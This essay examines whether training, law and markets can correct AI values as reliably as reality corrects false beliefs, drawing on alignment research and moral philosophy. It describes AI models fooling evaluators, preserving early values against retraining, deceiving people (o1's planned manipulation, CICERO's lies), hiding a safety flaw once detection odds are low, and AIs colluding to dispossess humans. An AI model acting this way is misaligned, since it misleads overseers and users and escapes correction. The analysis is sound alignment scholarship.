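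### Reward as a chisel

If judging well doesn't make an AI care, training has to. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner criticises the common idea that developers should write down a measure that fully captures what they want, then make the AI care only about maximising it. Turner thinks both steps are extremely hard and neither is necessary. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. He compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal.

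An AI that cares about a high score from a diamond evaluator will therefore look for plans that fool the evaluator, and Turner is 95% confident that such plans will exist. An AI that cares about diamonds themselves gains nothing by looking for such plans. Similarly, an AI that wanted sound bridges would have no reason to exploit a rater's tendency to be swayed by polish.

Yudkowsky agrees that the loss function corrects the AI, but objects that it "doesn't capture what you really want", since deceiving raters can raise their ratings. Turner replies that a loss function doesn't have to capture a goal. If he is right, a rater's blind spot does harm only when the AI encounters it in training and the reward strengthens the wrong computation. That makes rare blind spots less alarming, but it doesn't help much with a consistent two-point bonus for polish, which would affect nearly every practice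 report.

Turner also expects an AI to protect the values it forms early. An AI that already cares about making bananas has a reason to steer its later training so that it keeps caring, because otherwise there will be fewer bananas. But an AI with an early desire for signatures would have the same reason to preserve that desire. Turner says his argument is not airtight and that the main difficulty is still that training might instil the wrong values.

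### Pope's case against the evolution analogy

Turner and Quintin Pope think that an individual person's development is a better guide to AI training than natural selection is. Pope points out that each brain starts learning afresh and continues throughout life. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like the products of separate training runs on different data than like a single system that evolution trained and that now faces new conditions, as the usual story has it. The contrast between them is therefore little evidence of how one trained AI will behave in a new situation.

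He adds that natural selection shaped human values in a way no sensible developer would copy. It produced a brain whose learning signals do not include genetic fitness, and that brain then learned without any correction from selection. He compares worrying about AI on this basis to worrying that cars explode because one manufacturer used landmines as hubcaps.

In another post, Pope explains the human taste for ice cream through individual learning. People eat it, the brain's reward circuits respond, and they want more. He concludes that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions. A critic asked whether this just meant using the true reward function. Pope replied that doing so would be enough but not easy, because developers often don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards. His account doesn't depend on evolution, but it leaves the problem of unreliable reward signals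 unsolved.

Pope also had more direct grounds for optimism. He listed eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways to spend computing power. He expected that none of the advances would interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, and urged researchers to test this. But people had made all these advances and could adjust the alignment techniques as they went. He saw more risk in AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because feedback loops could move them away from human values, but he thought the risk was manageable.

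*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's conclusion that nobody should cite evolution at all when forecasting AI. It argues that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. That objection is fair, but it doesn't answer Pope's point that ancient and modern people are more like separate training runs.

### How much the AI learns on its own

Steven Byrnes also thinks that natural selection is a poor model of AI training. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he replaces it with a story about Ev, an imaginary designer who builds humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to spread their genes, so she gives them drives, such as a liking for sweet food, and brains that learn. She tests them in Africa, adjusts the design and leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev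 planned and tested her design, as AI developers do. Each modern brain learned afresh, but in surroundings that earlier humans had created.

Byrnes traces Ev's surprise to a cycle in which people come up with ideas, select the good ones and build on them, with no fixed limit. He thinks Pope concentrates on how people pass ideas on and neglects how they select and build on them. An AI that ran the whole cycle by itself would keep creating situations its trainers had never considered.

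People can select ideas in two ways. They can test an idea against new outside evidence, as when engineers load a trial bridge until it breaks. They can also judge whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know, which Byrnes calls discernment. Mathematicians can make progress this way for a month with only pens and paper, and they built most of their subject before computers could check proofs. Pope had treated gathering new data as a limit on how fast an AI could extend its knowledge. Byrnes replies that researchers need discernment to choose experiments and interpret the results, and that many discoveries can be made from data already published.

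This complicates the asymmetry, because an AI that relies on discernment can change its beliefs a lot before reality tests them. Law and moral philosophy may have no decisive experiments. Byrnes still thinks capability has the advantage, for much the same reason as Yudkowsky.

He concludes that the two sides assume different amounts of independence for the AI. People can have preferences about things that nobody knows how to do. Byrnes can't make a super-plague, but he is against making one. If the footbridge AI works alongside engineers and suggests replacing the bolts with a new adhesive, they can ask how the adhesive ages and say what risk they will accept. As long as people follow the work this closely, the optimists have a good case. If the AI instead spends a year inventing its own materials and ways of testing them, it will face choices on which no rater ever gave an opinion. Its behaviour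 will then depend on its earlier training generalising well, which the pessimists doubt will happen.

Byrnes expects developers to build AIs that learn this independently, and he is mostly pessimistic about the result. In early 2025 he judged that public models did not yet do so to any significant degree, partly because they could not permanently discard ideas on their own when those ideas turned out to be wrong. Models whose weights stay fixed after release still cannot do this.

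One commenter objected that developers give language models far more guidance than Ev gave humans, including court judgments, philosophy books and millions of accounts of how people felt about what others did. Developers can also fix problems between model generations. Byrnes answered that current models' good behaviour can't settle the question, because they have not yet gone through the kind of independent learning that worries him. The same gap in the evidence limits the case for his pessimism, which rests on an imaginary designer and the history of an unsupervised species.

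## The view that law, markets and reputation can keep AI behaviour acceptable

The town with the footbridge doesn't know whether its human engineers love bridges or only want to be paid. But they all need licences and clients, and could lose both if a bridge collapsed, so the town mostly gets sound bridges anyway. Several writers think people can live with AI on similar terms. If they are right, developers could fail to give AI the values they intended without doing much harm.

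### Choosing a country by its laws

The economist Robin Hanson made this case in 2009, after a workshop where most of about two dozen experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asked what people would look for if they had to leave their country and pick another. He thought they would want a place where their skills earned a living, goods were cheap and the law kept theft and violence in check, and that few would compare surveys of national values.

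Hanson thought people should judge robots in much the same way. While robots are about as able as people, they should be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are far more able, people will be like retirees living on savings in a foreign country, and will mainly need the robots to respect property. He expected people to have a long and comfortable retirement if robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

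One reader objected that if developers can make robots value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other good values too. But a law-abiding robot may obey because it values obeying the law or because it wants to avoid penalties, and only the first kind of obedience requires developers to instil a value.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, from April 2010, Hanson replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that people could not expect to survive for long alongside powerful AI that was neutral about human existence. Hanson answered that people already keep the peace with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties. He argued that strangers need to know what behaviour to expect and to speak a language that others can translate, but beyond that they don't need to share values. He said these methods depend on commitments and on monitoring the acts that matter most. He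 recommended that people and AIs live among each other under the same institutions, so that many alliances would include both.

*Chalmers Reply #2* also proposes strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations can save and can pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. Once such contracts were deeply entrenched, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear that other contracts would break down too. Hanson grants that this approach could fail in some scenarios, but he thinks it is far easier than proving that an AI and all its successors will have benign values.

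### Changing values and making them matter less

Matthew Barnett made two separate arguments in 2024, one of them about what AIs will come to value. He argues that consumers and regulators will shape AI values more than developers' own morals will, and thought this was already happening with GPT-4. He expects companies to develop artificial general intelligence gradually, whereas many people picture the first team to build it choosing its values. These companies must obey regulations and will lose business if they ignore their customers. He concedes that the economics of training favour a few large firms, which weakens competition, and that a government might take over AI development entirely.

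Barnett assumes here that developers can give an AI the values they choose. The market influences which values they aim for, but training has to instil them. Customer complaints about evasive safety reports give a developer a reason to train a more candid model, but a developer whose customers prefer polish to candour has a reason to aim for polish.

Barnett's other argument, in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (2024), doesn't require anyone to change an AI's values. Barnett imagines a person hiring an AI that wants only more paperclips. The AI does its job well and spends its wages on paperclips. Barnett thinks that even very powerful AIs could prefer this arrangement, because their skills would earn them high wages, whereas an attempt to seize power might fail and bring punishment.

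Barnett called the hired AI aligned in one sense, because it is trying to do what its employer wants. Steven Byrnes replied that he would call it a misaligned AI that cooperates out of self-interest. Barnett answered that, by that standard, people who trade with strangers are routinely misaligned with each other, yet a diner and a restaurant get along. Byrnes agreed that people don't fully share one another's values, but noted that most don't want strangers to suffer. He worried that future AIs would be more misaligned with people than people are with each other.

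Byrnes's wording better fits the asymmetry between correcting beliefs and correcting values. The AI in the example may still want only paperclips after ten years of earning wages, so the example doesn't show that people can correct values as reliably as reality corrects beliefs. It does offer some reassurance that bad values may do little harm while behaving well benefits the AI, but only for as long as the wages and oversight continue. Penalties might also change what an agent wants, but that claim needs separate evidence.

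### Law as a coach

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026), Jack Boeglin, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, complains that writers on alignment usually treat law only as a way to judge when an AI has misbehaved. Boeglin wants developers to also train AI on legal duties and on the statutes and court decisions that spell them out. Boeglin defines an AI as under human control if it internalises human objectives and values, or if its surroundings effectively limit the risks when it doesn't. Boeglin considers regulation a mostly external control, and expects the duties in agency and contract law to do more to help AI internalise those objectives and values.

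Agency law covers people who act for others, such as lawyers and trustees. Boeglin applies it to a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which researchers told the model to maximise economic growth at all costs. The model then planned to convince a fictional urban planner that it shared the planner's top priority, sustainability. An AI that checked this plan against an agent's duties would find a breach of the duty of loyalty, which rules out undisclosed conflicts of interest.

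Boeglin also argues that law is easier to teach than ethics, because it supplies many worked examples and lawyers agree more about what is legal than people do about what is right. Boeglin's evidence is that American appeals courts uphold more than 90% of the lower-court decisions they review. That figure probably overstates the agreement, since appeals courts defer to trial judges on many questions, but the general point is plausible. Still, teaching an AI its duties doesn't make it care about them, so coaching faces the same difficulties as any other attempt to train values.

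Boeglin also discusses CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy. Meta trained it to be honest, but it broke deals and lied to win. Boeglin suggests that it might have stayed honest if it had earned no reward for wins achieved through deception. But deception is easier to recognise in a game with recorded messages and moves than in a long engineering report. Boeglin also suggests improving the reward signal itself, for example by rewarding a travel assistant for customers' satisfaction after the trip, when they have seen the hotel, instead of for completed bookings.

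Nobody could obey all the hundreds of thousands of American legal provisions, so Boeglin would let an AI concentrate on laws that carry meaningful sanctions and that officials regularly enforce. This is practical, but it teaches the AI to consider how likely enforcement is, and enforcement is least likely where violations are hard to see.

Boeglin rejects the legal scholar Bryan Casey's prediction that robots "will not maximize morality, but minimize liability", and thinks AI needs some ethical guidance beyond the law. Boeglin also assumes that AIs will almost always act for a person or company, and accepts that gaps in the law would matter much more if AIs acted independently, as Barnett's paperclip maximiser does.

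### When other people are part of reality

Defenders of law and markets can reasonably reply that an AI that needs customers, licences and partners has to predict how people will behave, as well as how much weight a bridge must carry. If it wrongly believes that the inspector never tests bolts, a plan that relies on that belief will fail. A rival bidding for the town's next bridge would also gain by finding an omission that the inspector missed. With enough people watching, honesty might be the easiest way for the AI to stay in business, whatever it wants.

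However, the failed plan corrects a belief about the inspector, and whether the AI then becomes honest depends on its chance of getting caught. Suppose a signature is worth 100 points to the AI and the penalty for getting caught is 400. If it has a 40% chance of getting caught hiding the flaw, the average penalty is 160, so it does better by being honest. If it learns enough about the inspector to cut that chance to 10%, the average penalty falls to 40, and it does better by hiding the flaw. The same knowledge would help an honest AI write a report that the inspector could follow. Accurate beliefs about people therefore help an agent get their approval whether or not it deserves it.

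*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a model learns from customers' choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played twenty different customers, who chose between pairs of pitches, and El and Zou trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' thoughts about the pitches. Llama trained this way won about 56% of contests against its untrained self, and real people preferred its pitches at a similar rate, 520 times out of 925. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

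The rise is small, and most pitches were accurate before and after. El and Zou ran similar tests with election messages and social media posts, and undesirable behaviour increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. In social media posts, Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The sales test covers only the moment of purchase, when customers know least about the product, because the simulated customers saw only the pitches and could not return a disappointing product or warn others about it.

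Customers can also fail to notice that they got a worse deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models trade their belongings in four parallel markets. In two of these markets, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these two markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. The price gap reflects Haiku's weaker negotiating, not misconduct, but customers who don't notice a worse deal won't penalise anyone for it, whatever the cause.

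*Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests reducing the motive for deception by giving AIs legal rights, so that they could pursue their aims openly and would have less reason to manipulate people. This might help with an AI that hides its goals because it fears how people would react to them. It would help less with the footbridge AI, which would still lose its signature if it mentioned the bolts.

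### Whether powerful AIs would keep the law

All of this assumes that people can impose a penalty once they notice a problem. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) doubts that Hanson can take this for granted, because the laws that protect people from murder and dispossession may not bind AIs that hold most of the hard power. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have values like ours from the premise that companies will train them to fit into the human economy.

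Katja Grace at first found Hanson's trust in law implausible, but later partly defended it. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who wants to break that commitment must win over a majority, weighted by power, before others find out. Each potential recruit might report the plot, and those who keep quiet risk punishment too. A majority that robbed one minority would also make later robberies easier, and some of its members could be the next victims. Neither deterrent depends on kindness, so both might work among AIs.

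Grace was less sure how much of today's stability comes from compassion, which AIs may lack. The treatment of criminals and hated minorities is a partial test, because many people wouldn't mind stealing from them. Grace thought these groups usually fared much better than they would without law, but had not looked into it extensively.

These plots are easier to detect than a misleading safety report because the plotters have to tell others what they intend. That may protect people from mass theft, but not from an AI that leaves corrosion out of a report, because the AI needs no accomplices to do so.

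Grace's defence weakens if society has an obvious dividing line between people and AIs. Plotters could then expect other AIs to join them and only humans to be robbed. Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, doubted that AIs would form a single side. Clever people could unite against everyone else, but they have different interests and don't see themselves as a group.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs might not see another AI as a thief for taking people's property, just as a man's neighbours don't see him as a thief for taking eggs from his hens. Guive Assadi disagrees in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that property is secure because everyone expects everyone else to respect it, so taking it from people would weaken that expectation and threaten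 the AIs' own property, even if human labour had become worthless. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he contrasts this argument with a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who expect AIs to go on hiring people for work such as maintaining data centres.

Assadi has a point about the hens, which never owned anything under the farmer's laws. But Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a new AI that they all trust. People couldn't reliably tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. Plotters with such tools could screen their recruits, which would make the leaks Grace relies on less likely. An AI could then have good reason to deal honestly with other AIs, which would catch it cheating, but much less reason to be honest with people.

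## Whether values have facts to answer to

An engineer can measure how fast road salt corrodes an anchor bolt, but not whether it was wrong to leave the result out of a safety report. Many philosophers explain this difference by arguing that beliefs are true or false, whereas a desire for something for its own sake is neither. If they are right, nothing that happens could show such a desire to be false, which would be a simple explanation of the asymmetry. Other philosophers reply that experience tests values too. Their replies count against the asymmetry only if experience can test what people want for its own sake, and not just their beliefs about how to get things or what will satisfy them.

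### Hume's fruit

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can tell right from wrong by reason alone. Reason finds out what is true, and a belief is true if it agrees with the facts or with the relations between ideas that mathematicians study. A passion such as anger doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false. Moral views also move people to act, which Hume thought reason alone could never do.

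Hume's example is a man who sees a disagreeable fruit at a distance and wants it because he thinks it will be delicious. He also chooses a bad way of reaching it. Hume counts two errors and denies that there could be a third. Reality can expose both, since the man's ladder may fall short, or he may get the fruit and spit it out. But if he knew exactly how the fruit tasted and how to reach it, and wanted it anyway, he would have no mistaken belief for reality to correct.

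The section ends with a more famous passage, in which Hume observes that moral writers start by stating what is the case and then, without explanation, move to what ought to be. The fact that the bolts will fail in fifteen years doesn't imply that the report ought to mention them without a further premise, such as that the town's safety matters. This passage is about logical inference. Someone's values could still improve with experience even if nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", so the fruit example is more useful for understanding the asymmetry.

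### The shopper and the detective

Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, gave an example that many later philosophers use. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his basket. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket holds margarine, the detective should correct that entry. If the shopper's own list says "butter", he has bought the wrong thing and can't fix that by crossing out the word.

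Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A belief, like the detective's list, is supposed to match the world, while a desire, like the shopper's list, sets out what the world would have to be like to satisfy it. Anscombe was writing about intentions, and others extended the idea to desires in general. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) reject this extended account but call it the most influential modern version of Hume's claim.

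The metaphor is hard to make precise. A forecast of sunshine and a hope for it both fail to match a rainy day. People sometimes cling to a belief after evidence has refuted it, or stop wanting something once they see they can't have it. The detective corrects his list only because somebody wants an accurate one.

Even so, the picture helps explain why failure affects beliefs and desires differently. If the footbridge AI finds that the inspector hasn't signed, it has to stop believing that he has signed. But the missing signature gives it no reason to stop wanting one, and that desire gives it a reason to try to get him to sign.

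### Whether wanting could be a kind of believing

Hume's gap would close if wanting something were the same as believing it to be good. Evidence about what is good would then correct desires as directly as evidence about crowds corrects load estimates. In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis stated a simple version of this idea, which he called Desire as Belief, and used decision theory to argue that it leads to absurdity. The thesis is that, for any proposition A,

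V(A) = P(A is good)

Here V(A) is how strongly a rational person wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the probability the person gives to a statement.

A small example shows the conflict. Ann thinks it 50% likely that the town will build a bridge and 50% likely that building it would be good, and she treats the two as unrelated. Desire as Belief sets her desire for the bridge at one half. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of the two statements is true. This rules out the case where the town doesn't build and building wouldn't be good, which was one of four equally likely cases. Building would be good in two of the three remaining cases, so her desire should rise to two thirds.

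Next Ann learns that the town will build. Two combinations are left, and building is good in one of them, so according to Desire as Belief her desire should drop back to a half. But in the decision theory Lewis used, how much Ann wants the bridge depends on how good she expects things to be if the town builds it, and learning only that the town will build it can't change that. Desire as Belief therefore gives her two different strengths of desire where the decision theory allows only one.

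Lewis's argument assumes that the thesis holds for every rational person and continues to hold as that person learns more. It also assumes a standard rule for revising probabilities, Jeffrey conditionalising. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that Lewis's opponents could answer him by adopting a version of causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about, or by saying that the refutation applies only to impossibly idealised agents. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reports that critics have mostly accepted the proof and disputed how much it matters, but he argues that it is unsound.

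The main reply changes the thesis slightly. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person's desire for something matches how good they expect it to be, which allows for degrees of goodness and is consistent with decision theory. On this view, Ann's desire follows how good she expects things to be if the town builds, so it stays at a half throughout. *Desire Expectation Invariance*, a later paper, also finds that desires can consistently follow expected goodness, provided that the content of claims about value isn't fixed.

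Broome thinks Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept this proposal, so it can't settle their dispute. A follower of Hume can say that "good" here measures only what Ann already cares about. Learning that the bridge will flood her street would then make her want the bridge less without changing how much she cares about her house. Experience would correct her final values only if it also gave her evidence about what is worth caring about.

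### Quine on the missing checkpoints

W. V. Quine doubted that observation supplies such evidence. In "On the Nature of Moral Values" (1978), his only publication devoted to ethics according to Alican's *Quine on Ethics* (2021), he regrets the "methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". A scientist can test a prediction against natural events that don't depend on the theory, but, Quine writes, "we can judge the morality of an act only by our moral standards themselves". In his view, scientific theories therefore keep some claim to match the world, while moral judgments can only be made to fit with one another.

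Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, explains that Quine thought ethics lacks the observation sentences that science uses as a final check on its theories. An observation sentence, such as "It's raining", is one that everyone present who knows the language will accept or reject together. Quine considered whether "That's outrageous" could serve as one in ethics. Everyone who sees a man stealing a wreath might condemn it, but people also call acts outrageous because of background facts that some witnesses don't know. For example, someone who watched the footbridge AI's report arrive on the inspector's desk would see nothing outrageous about it.

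Quine's Harvard colleague Morton White replied that this is a matter of degree. Scientists who say "That's green" because an instrument has detected a certain wavelength also rely on knowledge that most people lack. White thought moral feelings could test principles much as sensations test theories. A chemist who expects litmus paper to turn red and sees it turn green has to revise something, and so does a person whose principles condemn an act that feels permissible on reflection.

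White's test can change what people think is right, and perhaps what they care about. But it compares a person's principles with their own feelings, so someone who lacks the feelings will not notice any conflict. Sinclair doubts that feelings of obligation can serve as moral observations, but thinks we can test some moral claims through the senses in other ways. He also thinks both men exaggerated how much observation matters to justifying claims in either field.

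### Protons and cruelty

Gilbert Harman drew the contrast differently in 1977. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, which makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else sees children set fire to a cat and thinks, "That's wrong!" According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), Harman accepts that both people are observing something and relying on background beliefs. He thinks the difference lies in what explains their thoughts.

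To explain why the physicist thought of a proton, we have to suppose that a proton went by. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) presents Harman's argument that the witness's belief that cruelty to animals is wrong best explains the witness's thought, without assuming that it really is wrong.

Nicholas Sturgeon disagreed. One way to test whether something explains a thought is to ask whether the person would have had the thought without it. Suppose the children's act had not been wrong. On one reading, this means they did something different, such as burning a toy cat. The witness would not have condemned that, so on this reading the wrongness passes the test.

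On another reading, the children burn the cat exactly as before, but the witness's whole moral outlook is mistaken and the act isn't wrong. The witness would still have condemned it, so its wrongness fails the test. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the proton fails in the same way. If the physicist's theory were so mistaken that vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still have thought she saw one. On either reading, the moral fact and the physical fact get the same result.

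If Sturgeon is right, Harman has not shown that moral facts have no effect on moral beliefs, and experience may be able to correct those beliefs. But correcting a moral belief need not change a person's final values. One of the children might agree that burning a cat is cruel and enjoy it for that very reason. This child has no false belief about the act, and Sturgeon's reply gives no reason to expect the enjoyment to fade.

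### Railton's dehydrated traveller

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives a fuller account of how experience could change what people want. He argues that facts about value can help explain people's experience only if they meet two conditions. The first, which he calls independence, is that they hold regardless of what anyone thinks of them. The second, feedback, is that they affect people in ways that shape thought and action.

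Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk will make him worse. To define what is good for Lonnie, Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of him who knows all the facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make this the right answer, whatever Lonnie believes.

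Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he sees a sign for 7-Up, buys some because it is familiar, and starts to recover. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill and to dislike milk, without ever learning about dehydration. He didn't reason his way to this preference, and he may now like the drinks for themselves, though perhaps he has only learned a means to feeling better, which he wanted all along. Quine describes the same kind of change, in which people learn that one thing leads to something they prize and then come to prize the first thing too. Experience can therefore give people new final values, and presumably weaken old ones.

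This is an exception to any claim that only people can change an agent's values, but the feedback moves Lonnie's wants towards what suits Lonnie. Railton accepts that some people may by nature need unappealing things in order to flourish. He also mentions a worker promoted to management who becomes less inclined to respond to employees' grievances than he had once wanted managers to be. The worker's wants have adapted to his new position, and his old workmates could reasonably think he has become worse. The process is unreliable even for a person's own good, since Railton thinks many people never recognise some of their most basic interests.

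### Unrest as feedback

Railton defines morality by what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. He compares moral explanations with the explanation of why a roof collapsed under snow. Someone might say the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights instead of two-by-sixes, where "ought" describes what a roof needs to stand. Similarly, a society that discounts one group's interests has a potential for unrest, which may appear as alienation, low morale or weakening authority.

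If the group can force concessions, the society's norms move towards giving its interests more weight. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudal estates and movements for voting rights and collective bargaining. This pressure differs from ordinary disapproval because discontent can build up while everyone still believes the society is just. Rulers can delay the pressure by persuading people that the arrangements are fair, but people may still suffer under them.

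The pressure also depends on how much power a group has. A neglected group may be too scattered to organise or too frightened to try, and its members may have been raised not to want what they lack. Children and future generations can't organise at all. Railton points out that plantation slavery in the New World emerged late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. He expects the mechanism to work best for rules against violence, theft and broken promises, where almost everyone can harm almost everyone else, and less well where one side has much more power to do harm. He also says that individuals generally get more direct and reliable feedback than societies do.

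It is also unclear whose values the unrest corrects. A landowner facing a revolt can offer his tenants better terms or hire more guards. Either might restore order without making him care more about the tenants. But if he offers better terms, his children will grow up under different rules and may come to believe in them. So unrest could improve a society's final values over generations without improving those of the people who first had to respond to it.

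### Dewey's burning houses

The American philosopher John Dewey would have objected to asking whether experience reaches final values, because he denied that people have ends whose worth is fixed apart from the means. *Theory of Valuation* (1939) uses a comic story by Charles Lamb in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down houses whenever they want pork. Dewey says this would not be absurd if the value of an end had nothing to do with the value of the means. In his view, people learn what an aim is worth by pursuing it and living with all the consequences.

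Much ordinary learning fits this description. A woman who has put her career first may get the post she wanted, feel lonely, and care less about promotion. But her ambition fails the test because she also wants company. The villagers in the story have a reason to stop burning houses because they need somewhere to live. Someone who wanted only pork, and could always burn other people's houses, would have no reason to stop.

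Owen Flanagan similarly suggested, in reply to Quine, that practice could test ethical theories as observation tests scientific ones. People would judge a theory of the good life by how well it worked. As Oyedola and Oyedola (2012) report in *On Gibson's Defence of Quinean Ethics*, Roger Gibson answered that this tests values only as means to some desired end, and that the ultimate ends would remain "unreduced, and so unjustified".

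Dewey could answer that hardly anyone has a single ultimate end. Most people have many conflicting wants, and experience can correct each in light of the others. This correction does reach final values, at least in people. How good the result is depends on the person's other wants and on who bears the consequences. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who draws on Dewey, treats the abolition of slavery as a case of moral learning, but many slaveholders had lived comfortably with the results of their values.

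### Moral truths that cost nothing to ignore

None of this settles whether moral truths exist. People often confuse that question with whether an agent that ignored such truths would suffer for it. Hume separated the two when he wrote, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it."

Railton develops the point through a character he takes from Hume, a "sensible knave" who cheats or steals whenever it suits him. Railton's Knave admits that his attitude is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" He understands justice well and takes care to distinguish people who are just from those who only seem so, because this makes him a better cheat. Railton believes that moral claims can be objectively true and that they apply to Knave, but that a rational person may have no reason to obey them. A moral realist can therefore accept that physical reality corrects false beliefs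 more reliably than human sanctions correct bad values.

Sanctions could also work reliably even if there were no moral truths. In a small village where everyone soon hears of a broken promise, cheating might ruin anyone who tried it. Disproving moral realism would therefore not establish that physical reality corrects false beliefs more reliably than sanctions correct bad values.

Some realists think that moral truths give every rational being a reason to act, whatever it wants. On their view Knave is irrational, but he could still get away with the diamonds, whereas his plan would fail if he had mistaken the guard's hours. These realists still need to show that capable agents are moved by the moral truths they recognise, and Hume thought nobody could prove this in advance for every kind of mind. Most people care to some extent about what they believe is right, which is some evidence about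 human beings but much weaker evidence about minds formed in other ways.

Railton also applies his argument about reasons to beliefs. Suppose a man has confused his memories of two old acquaintances, so that he believes contradictory things about one of them. The contradiction is a logical error, but he may have no good reason to search his memory for it. Railton compares the search to leaving suburban New Jersey to hunt alligators in a Georgia swamp, on the off chance of being stranded there one day. On this view, reasons to correct a false belief depend on what the agent wants, as reasons to behave well do. Physical reality can still correct beliefs more reliably than sanctions correct values, since almost any aim requires many true beliefs. But the man's confusion will harm him only if he someday has to rely on those memories.

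## False beliefs that reality leaves in place

Railton's confused man may go through life without ever relying on the memories he has mixed up. The asymmetry assumes that such luck is fairly unusual, and that false beliefs generally lead to failures that correct them. For that to happen, four conditions have to hold:

1. The belief predicts something that could turn out otherwise.
2. The agent acts in a way that lets the prediction fail.
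3. The agent, or whoever updates it, sees the failure and traces it to the belief.
4. The error costs the agent more than accuracy would, counting the cost of finding out.

The festival on the footbridge can meet all four, if investigators blame the crowd estimate and the town stops hiring designers that use it.

Some beliefs predict nothing in particular. Suppose the townspeople think a river spirit protects their bridge unless somebody offends it. They will credit the spirit if the bridge stands and conclude that somebody offended it if the bridge falls, so no load test could count against the belief. Sperber (2009) points out in *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs* that people get most of their beliefs, including most of their false ones, from other people. People can pass on a belief like this one for generations without anyone's plans depending on it.

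### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, or on a cold one either (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*). The cat's belief about cold stoves implies a clear prediction, but she never tests it. Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that the same thing happens to anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't.

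Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its average payoff is 0. A learner keeps trying it until the average payoff so far falls below 0, and then drops it for good. Half of all learners lose on the first try and stop, believing that the option pays −1. Another eighth win once, lose twice and stop after three tries, believing that it pays −1/3. A sixteenth stop after five tries, believing −1/5. If the learners can go on indefinitely, all of them eventually stop, and their final beliefs average about −0.57. Further tries can lower the estimate of a learner who overrates the option, but a learner who underrates it has stopped trying it and so sees no more payoffs that could raise the estimate.

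The bias also appears when learners sample less without stopping entirely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives an example in which payoffs vary around a true average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. An early average of +1 shrinks to about 1/6 after ten more samples, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to about −2/3 after one more. The final estimates average −0.141, and 59% of them are too low. The bias fades with more samples, but a learner who has lost interest collects them slowly.

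Better reasoning only partly helps. Denrell proves that ideal Bayesian learners, who weigh each piece of evidence correctly, make estimates that are right on average, but that most of them still underestimate an option if they sample it less after a bad start. Replacing unsuccessful agents doesn't remove the problem either. Denrell and March find that competitive selection is also biased against risky and unfamiliar options. Learners who adapt more slowly or less precisely are more willing to try such options, but they also stay longer with bad ones.

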